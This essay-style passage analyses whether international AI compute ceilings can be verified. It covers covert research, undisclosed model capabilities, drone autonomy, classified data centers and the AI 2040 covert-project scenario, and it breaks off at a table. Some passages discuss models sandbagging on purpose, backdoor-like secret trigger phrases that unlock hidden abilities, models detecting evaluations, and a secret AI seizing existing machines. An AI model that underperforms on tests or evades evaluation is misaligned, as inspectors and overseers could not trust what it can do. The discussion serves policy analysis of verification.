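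Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilot projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo was building a system that uses network taps and reruns on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team at the site tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

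Testing on a single rack can reveal many design errors, but it cannot show how well the system would work during a training run across thousands of chips or against a state that has years to practice on its own copy of the equipment. Nobody has yet published a test of the complete system under those conditions.

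## Secret research and undisclosed model capabilities

Chip registers, power meters and network taps measure computing, which most proposals use as a stand-in for capability. An actor could keep every training run under the FLOP limit and still build a more capable AI system than the parties meant to allow.

An actor could secretly exceed the ceiling by using better algorithms. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, to train a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but V3 does have a more efficient design, which uses only part of the model for each word.

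Better training data can also save computation. Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold saving from a new dataset in 2024, though most of the older datasets they compared were within a factor of three of one another. A developer can also have a finished model do more computation before it answers. Ho and Berg estimated that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. These models use more compute to run, but a limit on training doesn't count that. The developer could also report its training honestly without disclosing what the model can do.

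Savings of this kind don't simply multiply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which also discusses the estimates for data and reasoning, reports that a set of improvements that would have reduced compute by a factor of 21.7 if their savings multiplied reduced it by a factor of 7.9. But a tenfold saving is enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest proposed ceiling, to do the work of a run of 10^25.

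### What eight chips can discover

A compute limit might also slow the research that produces better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. From each innovation's original paper, Barnett added up the computation for every model the researchers had trained and noted the hardware they had used.

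About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 such chips without registering them. A cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model that took about 10^21 FLOP to train, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

The Transformer, the most important innovation in the catalog, was also one of those that took the least computation to develop. Nearly all current language models use this design. Its inventors tested it on a single machine with eight chips from 2016, and their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 11 hours. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. The inventors of ZeRO, a method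 for spreading a model over many chips, had hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and any later work to confirm that an idea held up in larger models. They also leave out whatever companies have discovered and kept secret. But researchers short of chips would probably use them more carefully.

The computation used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a secret laboratory with that many chips would be much harder to hide than one with eight.

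### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small laboratories would miss much of the benefit of a better design, because the benefit grows with scale. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. To reach the same performance, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation at an easy level and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

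They calculated that another change saved a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data, and stopped. All the improvements in the study together save a factor of 3,360. Because savings multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

(log 352 + log 3.7) ÷ log 3,360 ≈ 0.88.

So two innovations that become more valuable with scale account for 88% of the progress.

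The second one shows how small experiments can mislead. Researchers had misjudged the balance between model size and data partly because they worked it out from models that were too small. A laboratory with eight chips could make the same sort of mistake and drop its best idea or spend a year on a useless one. The problem might be even worse for entirely new approaches, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that people may recognize them only after heavy investment.

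The factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The study also stops at 2023, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models.

I don't think the two studies contradict each other. The Transformer took little compute to invent and was already about eight times better in tiny experiments, but its inventors could not have learned from eight chips how much the advantage would grow. A covert laboratory could probably find some good ideas this way, but it would be bad at telling which were worth a large training run.

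How freely an actor can test new ideas depends on the ceiling. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, it can legally test them in runs of 10^26. If the limit is 10^24 and inspectors review everything above 10^22, it has to hide any larger test or show its ideas to the inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends that inspectors check training code on monitored chips for methods that are new and relevant to advanced AI. An actor could then still develop an algorithm on a few hidden chips, but using it on its large declared clusters would risk detection.

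### Watching the researchers

Some proposals would therefore restrict research as well as compute. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify such restrictions but does not decide which research the parties should ban. For secret projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective. The American program that rewards people for reporting financial fraud is a possible model. It pays 10% to 30% of the money regulators collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known laboratories, Scher has more confidence in automated checks, such as AI systems that review code, but several human methods could start sooner.

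One way to detect secret research is to place full-time auditors inside the main AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a harder job in one respect, because forbidden work can look like permitted work, as it did in the Soviet biological institutes.

Laboratories could also register their research plans before starting work, as American researchers already do for clinical trials. This would mainly prevent accidental violations. A laboratory that skipped registration also could not claim that it had misunderstood the rules. Reviewers would find the plans hard to judge, because nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead.

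Interviews are practical because few people can do this work. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff, and Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from the inspectors, but if the home country is running the secret project, the researcher's employer would be overseeing the interview.

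Suppose each member of a secret team has an independent 5% chance of giving something away in an interview. If inspectors interview every member, they have a 92% chance of learning something from a team of fifty and a 40% chance from a team of ten. Good coaching would lower these chances.

Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared work doesn't explain. If its declared compute and methods have stayed the same but its new model is much better at mathematics, somebody has probably done undeclared research. But researchers can't predict very well what abilities a given amount of compute, data and algorithmic work will produce, so a surprising score would justify little more than an investigation. Inspectors also need access to the model to run these tests.

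Most of these methods start from a known organization or person. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge and considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. Scher and colleagues accept that states may be unable to see what a rival does inside its military facilities. Scher guesses that a legal ban would still cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mostly because investors and researchers would fear punishment. People working secretly for their own government would have less reason to fear it.

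### Results from unreleased models

Two discoveries in 2026 show that a developer can know about its models' capabilities before outsiders do. On July 28, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a scheme for signing data that was designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post from the next day, describes the model as "(still) unreleased". Anthropic had shown HAWK's designers the attack in June, so it knew about this capability at least four weeks before the public did.

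Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, which mentioned the discoveries publicly on December 2. The companies are withholding their methods and say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months", so outsiders can't work out, even now, how long the discoveries were secret.

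A similar case occurred in mathematics. In early December, OpenAI posted six papers, dated December 4, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of spheres. It also released a computer-checked proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers make further claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes the papers and the proof. They were the public's first evidence that OpenAI had an AI system that could produce such work.

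The companies were not breaking a treaty, and they had good reasons to delay some of the announcements. But counting their chips would not have revealed whether their models could do these things, and a company that wanted to keep such a result secret could have chosen not to publish it. Foreign intelligence services may have known more than the public.

Accidental leaks can also reveal undisclosed models, but a verifier could not rely on them. In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open on the internet, including a draft announcement of Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The files were exposed because a publishing system made them public by default.

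### Why a test shows only a minimum

Inspectors who get access to a model can use tests to prove that it has an ability, but a bad result doesn't prove that it lacks one. This makes a ceiling hard to verify, because the verifier wants to know that the model can't do more than the parties agreed. Scher says that establishing such an upper limit is not currently feasible.

The attack on HAWK shows how much a model's results depend on the way people use it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, after experts had studied HAWK for over two years. Several copies of the model worked together. One tried to dismiss the crucial idea as infeasible, and another found out how to make it work. The person in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project.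 Willison (2026) quotes some of the instructions, which largely tell the model not to give up or switch to an easier target.

Mythos Preview at first refused to work on the AES problem. An inspector who asked only once would have concluded that the model could not solve it.

Extra attempts make a large difference when software can check the answers. Suppose a model finds a certain proof once in every thousand attempts. An inspector who allows a hundred attempts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. An owner who can pay for 10,000 attempts will almost certainly get the proof. The inspector could run more attempts, but would have to guess how many the owner can afford and which tools the owner might invent next year.

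A model can also underperform on purpose. A December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Under a ceiling, the developer could give that instruction. It might train a model to fail at dangerous tasks unless the request contains a secret phrase, which an inspector would be unlikely to guess.

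Models are also getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them, and Scher notes that current tests are not robust to this. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK institute that many properties that help people catch AI agents misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected.

A verifier could reduce the uncertainty by testing for longer, with better tools and with permission to retrain the model. It could also set the limit for test results well below the level that worries the parties, though nobody knows how large that margin should be.

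### Having a model and using it

A forbidden model stored on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes chips, so the verifier has a second chance to catch a violation. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both cap computing speed as well as training. *A Narrow Path* sets the speed cap at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at roughly 100,000. A speed cap limits how much an actor can do with a model even if nobody else knows what the model can do.

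The restriction limits large-scale economic use much more than research. Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as in the network-tap calculations, and each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second. Then 100,000 chips can run 4 million copies at once, enough to do a noticeable share of a country's office work. Sixteen chips can run 640 copies, which is too few to transform an economy but enough for a large research team that works around the clock. A very large model would run more slowly, so these numbers are on the high side.

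A covert team using a secret model for AI research would still need chips for its experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats both experimental compute and the compute for running AI researchers as possible bottlenecks. If progress requires more of both as well as more capable models, a shortage of chips would limit how much a covert project gains from its secret model.

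Other uses need very little computing. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 at the prices customers pay. At $3 an hour each, that would rent about 550 H100s for the 60 hours, a small share of a large declared data center. Afterward the owner no longer needs the model, because the attack can be written up in a short document and carried out by other people on ordinary computers. Limits on large-scale use would do little to stop an actor that wanted only a handful of such discoveries.

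### Would rivals see superintelligence coming?

Researchers have argued about secrecy most directly in a debate over deterrence. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that MAIM assumes states can detect some level of AI progress and stop it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. A capability ceiling depends on much the same assumption, although rivals would have inspectors as well as spies to detect violations.

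In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could reliably observe AI progress. Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to it, because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, and the work may be spread over many laboratories.

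False alarms and missed advances would both be dangerous. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips, and sabotaging what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. The United States could also miss a new model design and respond too late. More spying might not reduce tensions, since spies who check on a rival's progress can also steal its methods. Each side might also spread false information to appear further behind than it is.

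Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think rivals would see quite a lot, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have lax security.

The two sides differ partly over speed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive stage to begin when AI systems do AI research by themselves. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that this stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act. A longer stage would also give rivals more time to discover a secret project. If they had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they would catch a two-year project 71% of the time,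 a six-month project 26% of the time, and a one-week project about 1% of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja are persuasive about the large projects of 2025. Their argument from size is less helpful for enforcing a ceiling, because inspectors would already know about the largest data centers, and a cheat would use a smaller one or hide the work inside a declared site. Their argument from lax security may not hold for long. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, and measures that keep out thieves also keep out foreign spies who might have warned of a violation.

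States could gain time by acting earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that with more transparency, states could agree on red lines further from superintelligence. A ceiling could likewise be set so far below the dangerous level that a cheater would need years to get from the ceiling to that level. If the ceiling is measured in FLOP, the parties would have to keep lowering it to preserve that distance.

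## Hidden automation in armed forces

Parties to a ceiling may also want to limit what AI controls in their armed forces, for instance by requiring a person to make every decision to use force. Counting computing power does little to verify such a rule. If each drone in a fleet of 10,000 carried a chip with 1% of an H100's capacity, the fleet would have 100 H100-equivalents, about as many as fit in one shipping container. The chips are also inside weapons that move around and that governments do not want to open.

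### Two drones that look the same

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, camera, radio and processor. The difference is whether a pilot or a program picks the target. A software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, and another can reverse the change before inspectors arrive.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that experts built a neutron detector for the INF Treaty to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They argue that AI systems offer no comparable physical measurement, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet supply evidence that all experts would accept.

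Reading a weapon's software may not reveal whether it is automated either. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that machine learning produces algorithms that even talented engineers cannot decipher. Few armed forces would agree to show inspectors all of a weapon's code, but many experts have assumed that inspectors would need it, since any part they had not seen could hide a program that controls the trigger.

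### A fleet of 10,000 drones

Suppose a state declares that people control all 10,000 of its attack drones. Software may fly a drone, but only a person may choose a target and fire. The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has published a test of inspections on such a fleet.

Inspectors could watch an exercise and jam the radio link to a few drones. If a drone then finds a new target and attacks it, the declaration is false. If it circles or flies home, the inspectors have learned little, because the owner could have loaded software that behaves this way for the exercise. A correctly declared drone might also appear to fail the test by completing an attack that its pilot ordered just before the link failed.

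Radio traffic is another clue. A pilot needs live video, which might take 2 megabits a second, so 1,000 piloted drones would need 2 gigabits a second. A verifier who detects far less has reason to ask whether people are choosing the targets. But the owner can encrypt the traffic and pad it with fake video. Some drones trail an optical fiber and send no radio signal, even though a pilot controls every move. Commands from the ground may not come from a person either, since the AI could be running in the ground station.

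The number of operators is another clue to hidden automation. Keeping 1,000 drones in the air around the clock, with one pilot each and three shifts, takes 3,000 pilots. If the state has only 150, it cannot be flying them that way. But 150 people are enough if each supervises 20 drones, which the agreement might allow. If every drone finds a possible target once in ten minutes, each supervisor has to make a decision every 30 seconds. The supervisor is formally in control but may just be accepting whatever the software suggests. The count can also be misleading because a state with few operators may be keeping most of its drones in storage, and a state with many operators may not be using them to fly the drones.

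Mittelsteadt suggests inspecting the hardware to see whether a weapon contains AI chips and which parts of it they control. This is some of the best evidence available, because a drone cannot pick its own targets from video without a processor that can analyze video. Inspectors could open a random sample of 300 drones, which would probably reveal hidden AI chips even if only 1% of the fleet had them. But an honest state may want such chips in all its drones so that they can navigate when an enemy jams satellite signals. Mechanics could also add a chip after the inspectors left.

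Inspectors could approve one version of the software, record its hash (the digital fingerprint that network taps also use) and compare it with the hash of the software on randomly chosen drones. They would have to read the memory with their own equipment, because a drone that calculates its own hash could be programmed to return the approved one. Even then, a match shows only what is installed that day. If loading new software takes five minutes per drone, 50 technicians can reload the whole fleet in about 17 hours. With 12 hours' notice, the minimum under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they could restore the approved version on 7,200 drones. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, because developers update drone software to cope with new kinds of jamming. Inspectors would have to approve each new version.

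After a battle, logs could show who approved each attack and when, but the owner writes the logs and could invent the approvals. If the owner had to hand over a hash of each day's logs that same day, it could not rewrite them later undetected, but it could still falsify them before hashing them. Many attack drones also destroy themselves and their logs when they hit the target. An enemy may learn more from wreckage, because it can examine the chips without anyone's permission.

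These checks are more useful together, but loading different software before an inspection can defeat the exercise, the hash comparison and any test of how the drone responds to commands. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. Frequent inspections might meet that standard if a state keeps autonomous software in its drones for years, but they would not if it keeps the software on a disk and loads it the night before a war.

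### Opening only part of a weapon

Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to make inspections less intrusive by dividing a weapon's software into its subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing. It would work as follows:

1. The owner keeps secret subsystems closed, including the operating system. Inspectors assume that these "quarantine zones" contain AI.
2. The owner opens the subsystems that AI must not control, such as the one that fires the weapon. These are "verification zones".
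3. Inspectors trace where commands to the open subsystems can come from.
4. If a command to fire could come from a closed subsystem, they treat the weapon as AI-controlled. If every route leads back to a person, the weapon passes.

Mittelsteadt draws an analogy to Apple, which would be much more willing to show inspectors the code for the iPhone's flashlight than the code for the whole operating system.

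On a remotely piloted drone, the command to fire arrives by radio, so the verification zone would have to extend through the ground station to the pilot's controls. The operating system can usually alter the programs it runs, so inspectors could not rely on the open code unless the firing circuit were physically separate. If the targeting software stayed closed, tracing the command would also not show how the pilot chose the target.

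To keep a weapon compliant after an inspection, Mittelsteadt proposes hashing the approved code and obfuscating it, or scrambling it so that it is hard to understand and alter. Obfuscation would probably hinder a field technician more than the state that wrote the code. Mittelsteadt also suggests attaching a sensor that measures Van Eck radiation, the weak electromagnetic signals that electronics give off. An unusual pattern could show that someone had changed the software. But spies can use the same signals to work out what a computer is processing, so the sensor could also be used to spy on the weapon. Mittelsteadt presents these ideas as starting points and says engineers still have to find out whether they are practical.

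In a study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify different agreements now and after five years of serious research. Rules on computing in data centers go from "no" to "yes", while rules on AI-enabled weapons go only from "very limited" to "limited". They attribute this partly to technical limits, but also conclude that detailed rules for mobile AI in sensitive areas such as weapons face "severe political challenges". To prove compliance, a state has to reveal information that it believes keeps it safe. For example, an enemy who knows how a drone recognizes targets can learn to fool it. Their conclusion is about detailed rules for how a device behaves, so a simple limit on the number of drones might be easier to agree on.

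### What the UN talks had settled by late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. By late 2026 they had agreed on a description of them, but they had no system for checking one another's weapons.

The GGE on LAWS is an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can qualify even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. Because the description depends on what a system *can* do, inspectors could not clear a drone just by watching a pilot fly it.

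Under the draft, each state would review whether its own new weapons were legal, test them and investigate possible violations internally. States could share their review practices voluntarily, bearing in mind national security. The draft contains no inspections. It also lets states keep "the minimum quantity necessary" of some weapons that they could not lawfully use, for training and for developing countermeasures, but it gives no number and no way to count them.

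The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. At a meeting the following week, Austria said that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, the group's chair listed the agreed elements as a description of the weapons, humanitarian law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, and did not mention outside verification. Russia wanted each state to decide what form human control should take, which would leave inspectors without a common standard. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

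Those negotiations did not begin. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night of the CCW's review conference in November. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. diplomats had replaced it with "elaborate" and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterward whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block one.

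### Classified data centers

Armed forces also use AI in their headquarters. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American program, JADC2, that would use AI to organize information from across the battlefield and speed up commanders' decisions. It also aims to include the systems that control nuclear weapons. A verifier cannot tell from an order whether an officer worked out the plan or accepted one from a model, but it can look for the data centers that large models need.

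Many of these computers are in classified facilities. Rival governments may know where such a facility is and how much power it uses, but its owner can legally keep its work secret. Supplying computing for secret work is a routine business. In June 2026, Amazon launched a cloud service for companies' classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). It also announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies. A July plan by CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos would put CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centers accredited for secret intelligence work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

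Reports of a secret $9 billion for American spy agencies' AI chips trace back to a May 2026 *New York Times* article, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The article relies on unnamed current and former officials, who said that the White House had approved the request but Congress had not yet approved the money. The administration was also redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. A White House spokesman would not discuss the chip shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims". The article is evidence of a plan, but it does not show that the agencies had bought the chips.

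The plan is large enough to matter for a ceiling. Part of the money would pay for power and cooling, but if half went to H100 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, it would buy about 144,000, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in under three months. The agencies wanted the chips mainly to test and use existing models, but they could also train new ones with them.

A treaty would have to either exempt such sites or give inspectors access to them. Harack and colleagues designed their verification methods assuming that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. Network taps and sealed facilities could in principle confirm that the work is permitted without revealing it. But an intelligence agency would have to allow a rival's equipment into a network built to stay off the public internet. Harack and colleagues also recommend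 keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would let inspectors visit the chips without seeing the rest of a military base.

An exemption is politically easier, but its size matters. One H100 can perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. To stop an exempt site from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year, the parties would have to limit it to about 32 H100-equivalents, far too few for an intelligence agency. For 10^27 FLOP, the limit would be about 32,000. A state could still reach twice the ceiling by running those 32,000 chips for two years. Rivals would have to assume that it was doing so, and might demand exemptions just as large.

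### Counting what inspectors can see

If the parties cannot check the software in weapons, they could count the weapons instead. Mittelsteadt would have inspectors assume that a closed subsystem contains AI until someone shows otherwise. A treaty could apply the same rule to whole drones, treating every armed drone as autonomous and limiting the total. Secret software updates would then not affect compliance. However, an honest state would have to give up piloted drones too.

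A limit of this kind could work for large drones, which need runways, hangars and specialized factories. Inspectors could watch the factory gates, as they did at Votkinsk. Small drones are much harder to count. If each one takes up a tenth of a cubic meter when packed, all 10,000 would fit in about 15 large shipping containers. Workshops can assemble them from motors, cameras and batteries that also go into civilian drones, so counts at factory gates would miss much of the production.

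Counting large computing sites would not fill that gap. A developer can train a model that recognizes tanks in a video on a few chips, far below any proposed ceiling, then copy it to every drone in the fleet. Counting sites is more useful for the large models that analyze intelligence or help command whole armies. Counting chips would also help enforce an exemption for classified sites, because inspectors could record each chip entering or leaving the building without learning anything about what it is used for. They would still need a complete register of chips, because a state could fill its exempt site with registered chips and put unregistered ones elsewhere.

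## A secret state project over decades: the AI 2040 scenario

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, contains the fullest published account of how a state might cheat for years. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The new scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can monitor, raise a shared ceiling on capability, pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches top human experts, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

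That ceiling is temporary, partly because of the risk of covert projects. A permanent ceiling would have to withstand the same cheating for much longer.

### Finding 98.5% of the chips

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how inspectors would find existing AI chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The team estimates that this would locate 98.5% of the chips. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Kokotajlo similarly estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare.

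Alexander applies the missing 1.5% to one country's chips, while the scenario's supplement on covert projects uses a share of the world's compute. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5% of the total is 3 million. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of its share would be 300,000.

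These percentages come from a model, since nobody has tried such a search. Chip smuggling suggests they may be optimistic. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total at the time. If a deal had begun then, inspectors would have had to find more than half of the smuggled chips, and all the other chips in the world, to reach 98.5%.

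### The project under the dam

In the scenario's main story about cheating, China secretly builds an AI project under a hydroelectric dam. AI 2040 assumes the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

A dam would suit such a project. If the chips were all H100s, the site would need about 750 megawatts, which the dam could supply without using the grid. Cooling would take about 35 cubic meters of water a second if the water warmed by 5°C, and large rivers carry many times that. Inspectors who knew the river's flow could still work out how much electricity the dam should be delivering and ask about any shortfall.

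AI 2040 predicts that the covert project will fall too far behind to matter. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2031 if there is no deal, a year after the slowdown would have begun. Under a deal, the covert project reaches it only in about 2044, even though it starts from the same knowledge and can read everything the open projects publish. A reader of the launch thread asked why one year of work should take more than ten.

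A member of the AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress, and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. The team's model is more complicated, but a simple rule gives a similar answer. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the covert project is about 14 times slower, so it would need about 14 years to match one year of the world's AI research.

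The estimated time depends heavily on the assumptions. The work takes about six years if speed rises with the cube root of compute, but 200 years if it rises in direct proportion. The supplement's median estimate of what China could hide was at one point 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. With that much compute, the square-root rule gives about eight years. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, objects that the case against covert projects depends on "plausible, but uncertain guesses" about how much compute they need.

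The scenario also assumes that algorithmic progress is held back. Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, which also helps a covert project. The team would therefore have the open projects advance mainly by adding chips, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a chip. Publication should slow research somewhat, since a company gains less from a discovery that it has to share. But Romeo Dean, a member of the team, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

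The team acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they have asked for more research on how to prevent, deter and detect such projects. One member thought inspectors would very likely detect a project of this size, but was more confident about 2040, by which time the scenario includes reliable lie detectors.

Even if AI 2040 is right, its argument doesn't apply to a fixed ceiling. The covert project loses a race against open projects that keep getting more chips, but it is very large relative to a limit on training compute. Its 500,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in any of the main proposals, in about 23 days.

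### Hidden chips after open development stops

*AI 2040* also sketches a Plan S, in which states shut AI development down for an unspecified time. In the launch thread, a member of the AI Futures Project said that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give more under Plan S. By 2040, a covert project could have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress. The member added that it was not obvious how this would turn out.

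A permanent ceiling is more like Plan S in this respect. Legal AI can spread through the economy but can't pass the ceiling, so a covert project takes the lead as soon as it passes the ceiling.

The commenter who had suggested a stricter shutdown was less worried about a covert project. They argued that governments that had agreed to destroy chip factories would be frightened of AI and might not want one. If one existed, they put the chance of espionage exposing it at over 70%, and other states would then bomb it. Its chips would also wear out, mostly within about five years. Even a successful project would need robots, factories and drones, which would be conspicuous in a world without advanced computing. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could instead try to take over computers and robots that already existed.

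Wear is the weakest of these objections. The American supercomputing center mentioned earlier replaced only about 0.45% of its Nvidia chips a year. Even if 5% of the project's chips failed each year, about 300,000 of an original 500,000 would still work after ten years. If the project's methods also became 1.5 times as efficient each year, those 300,000 chips could do about 35 times as much as the original 500,000 could at the start.

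Another commenter disputed the claim about motives, arguing that each government gains power by slightly exceeding the agreed limit, however dangerous it thinks AI is. In this commenter's view, more fear would lead governments to agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain by cheating on it. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them.

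Building many more legal chips makes hidden ones insignificant, but it also creates a danger if the deal collapses. Companies could then use the legal chips to race for superintelligence much faster than they could today. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes Tom Davidson's worry that Plan A piles up "dry tinder" in this way.

### How long insiders keep quiet

A project that lasts for decades needs people to keep a secret for decades. Suppose each person who knows has the same small chance p of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others. With N people over t years, the chance of at least one leak is

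1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

The physicist David Grimes used a similar model in a 2016 paper in *PLOS ONE* on whether large conspiracies could stay secret. He estimated p from three exposed secrets: the American surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the misuse of forensic evidence at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about four leaks per million people per year.

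The secret weapons programs described earlier fit that figure surprisingly well. Iraq's enrichment program employed about 27,000 people. If they all worked on it for ten years before the engineer fled in 1991, that is one major leak in 270,000 person-years, or about four per million. If the Soviet biological program had 30,000 staff, Pasechnik's defection after sixteen years gives about two per million. These estimates are crude because most of the staff knew little, and some may have talked to foreign spies without anyone finding out.

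| Project | p = 4 in a million | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
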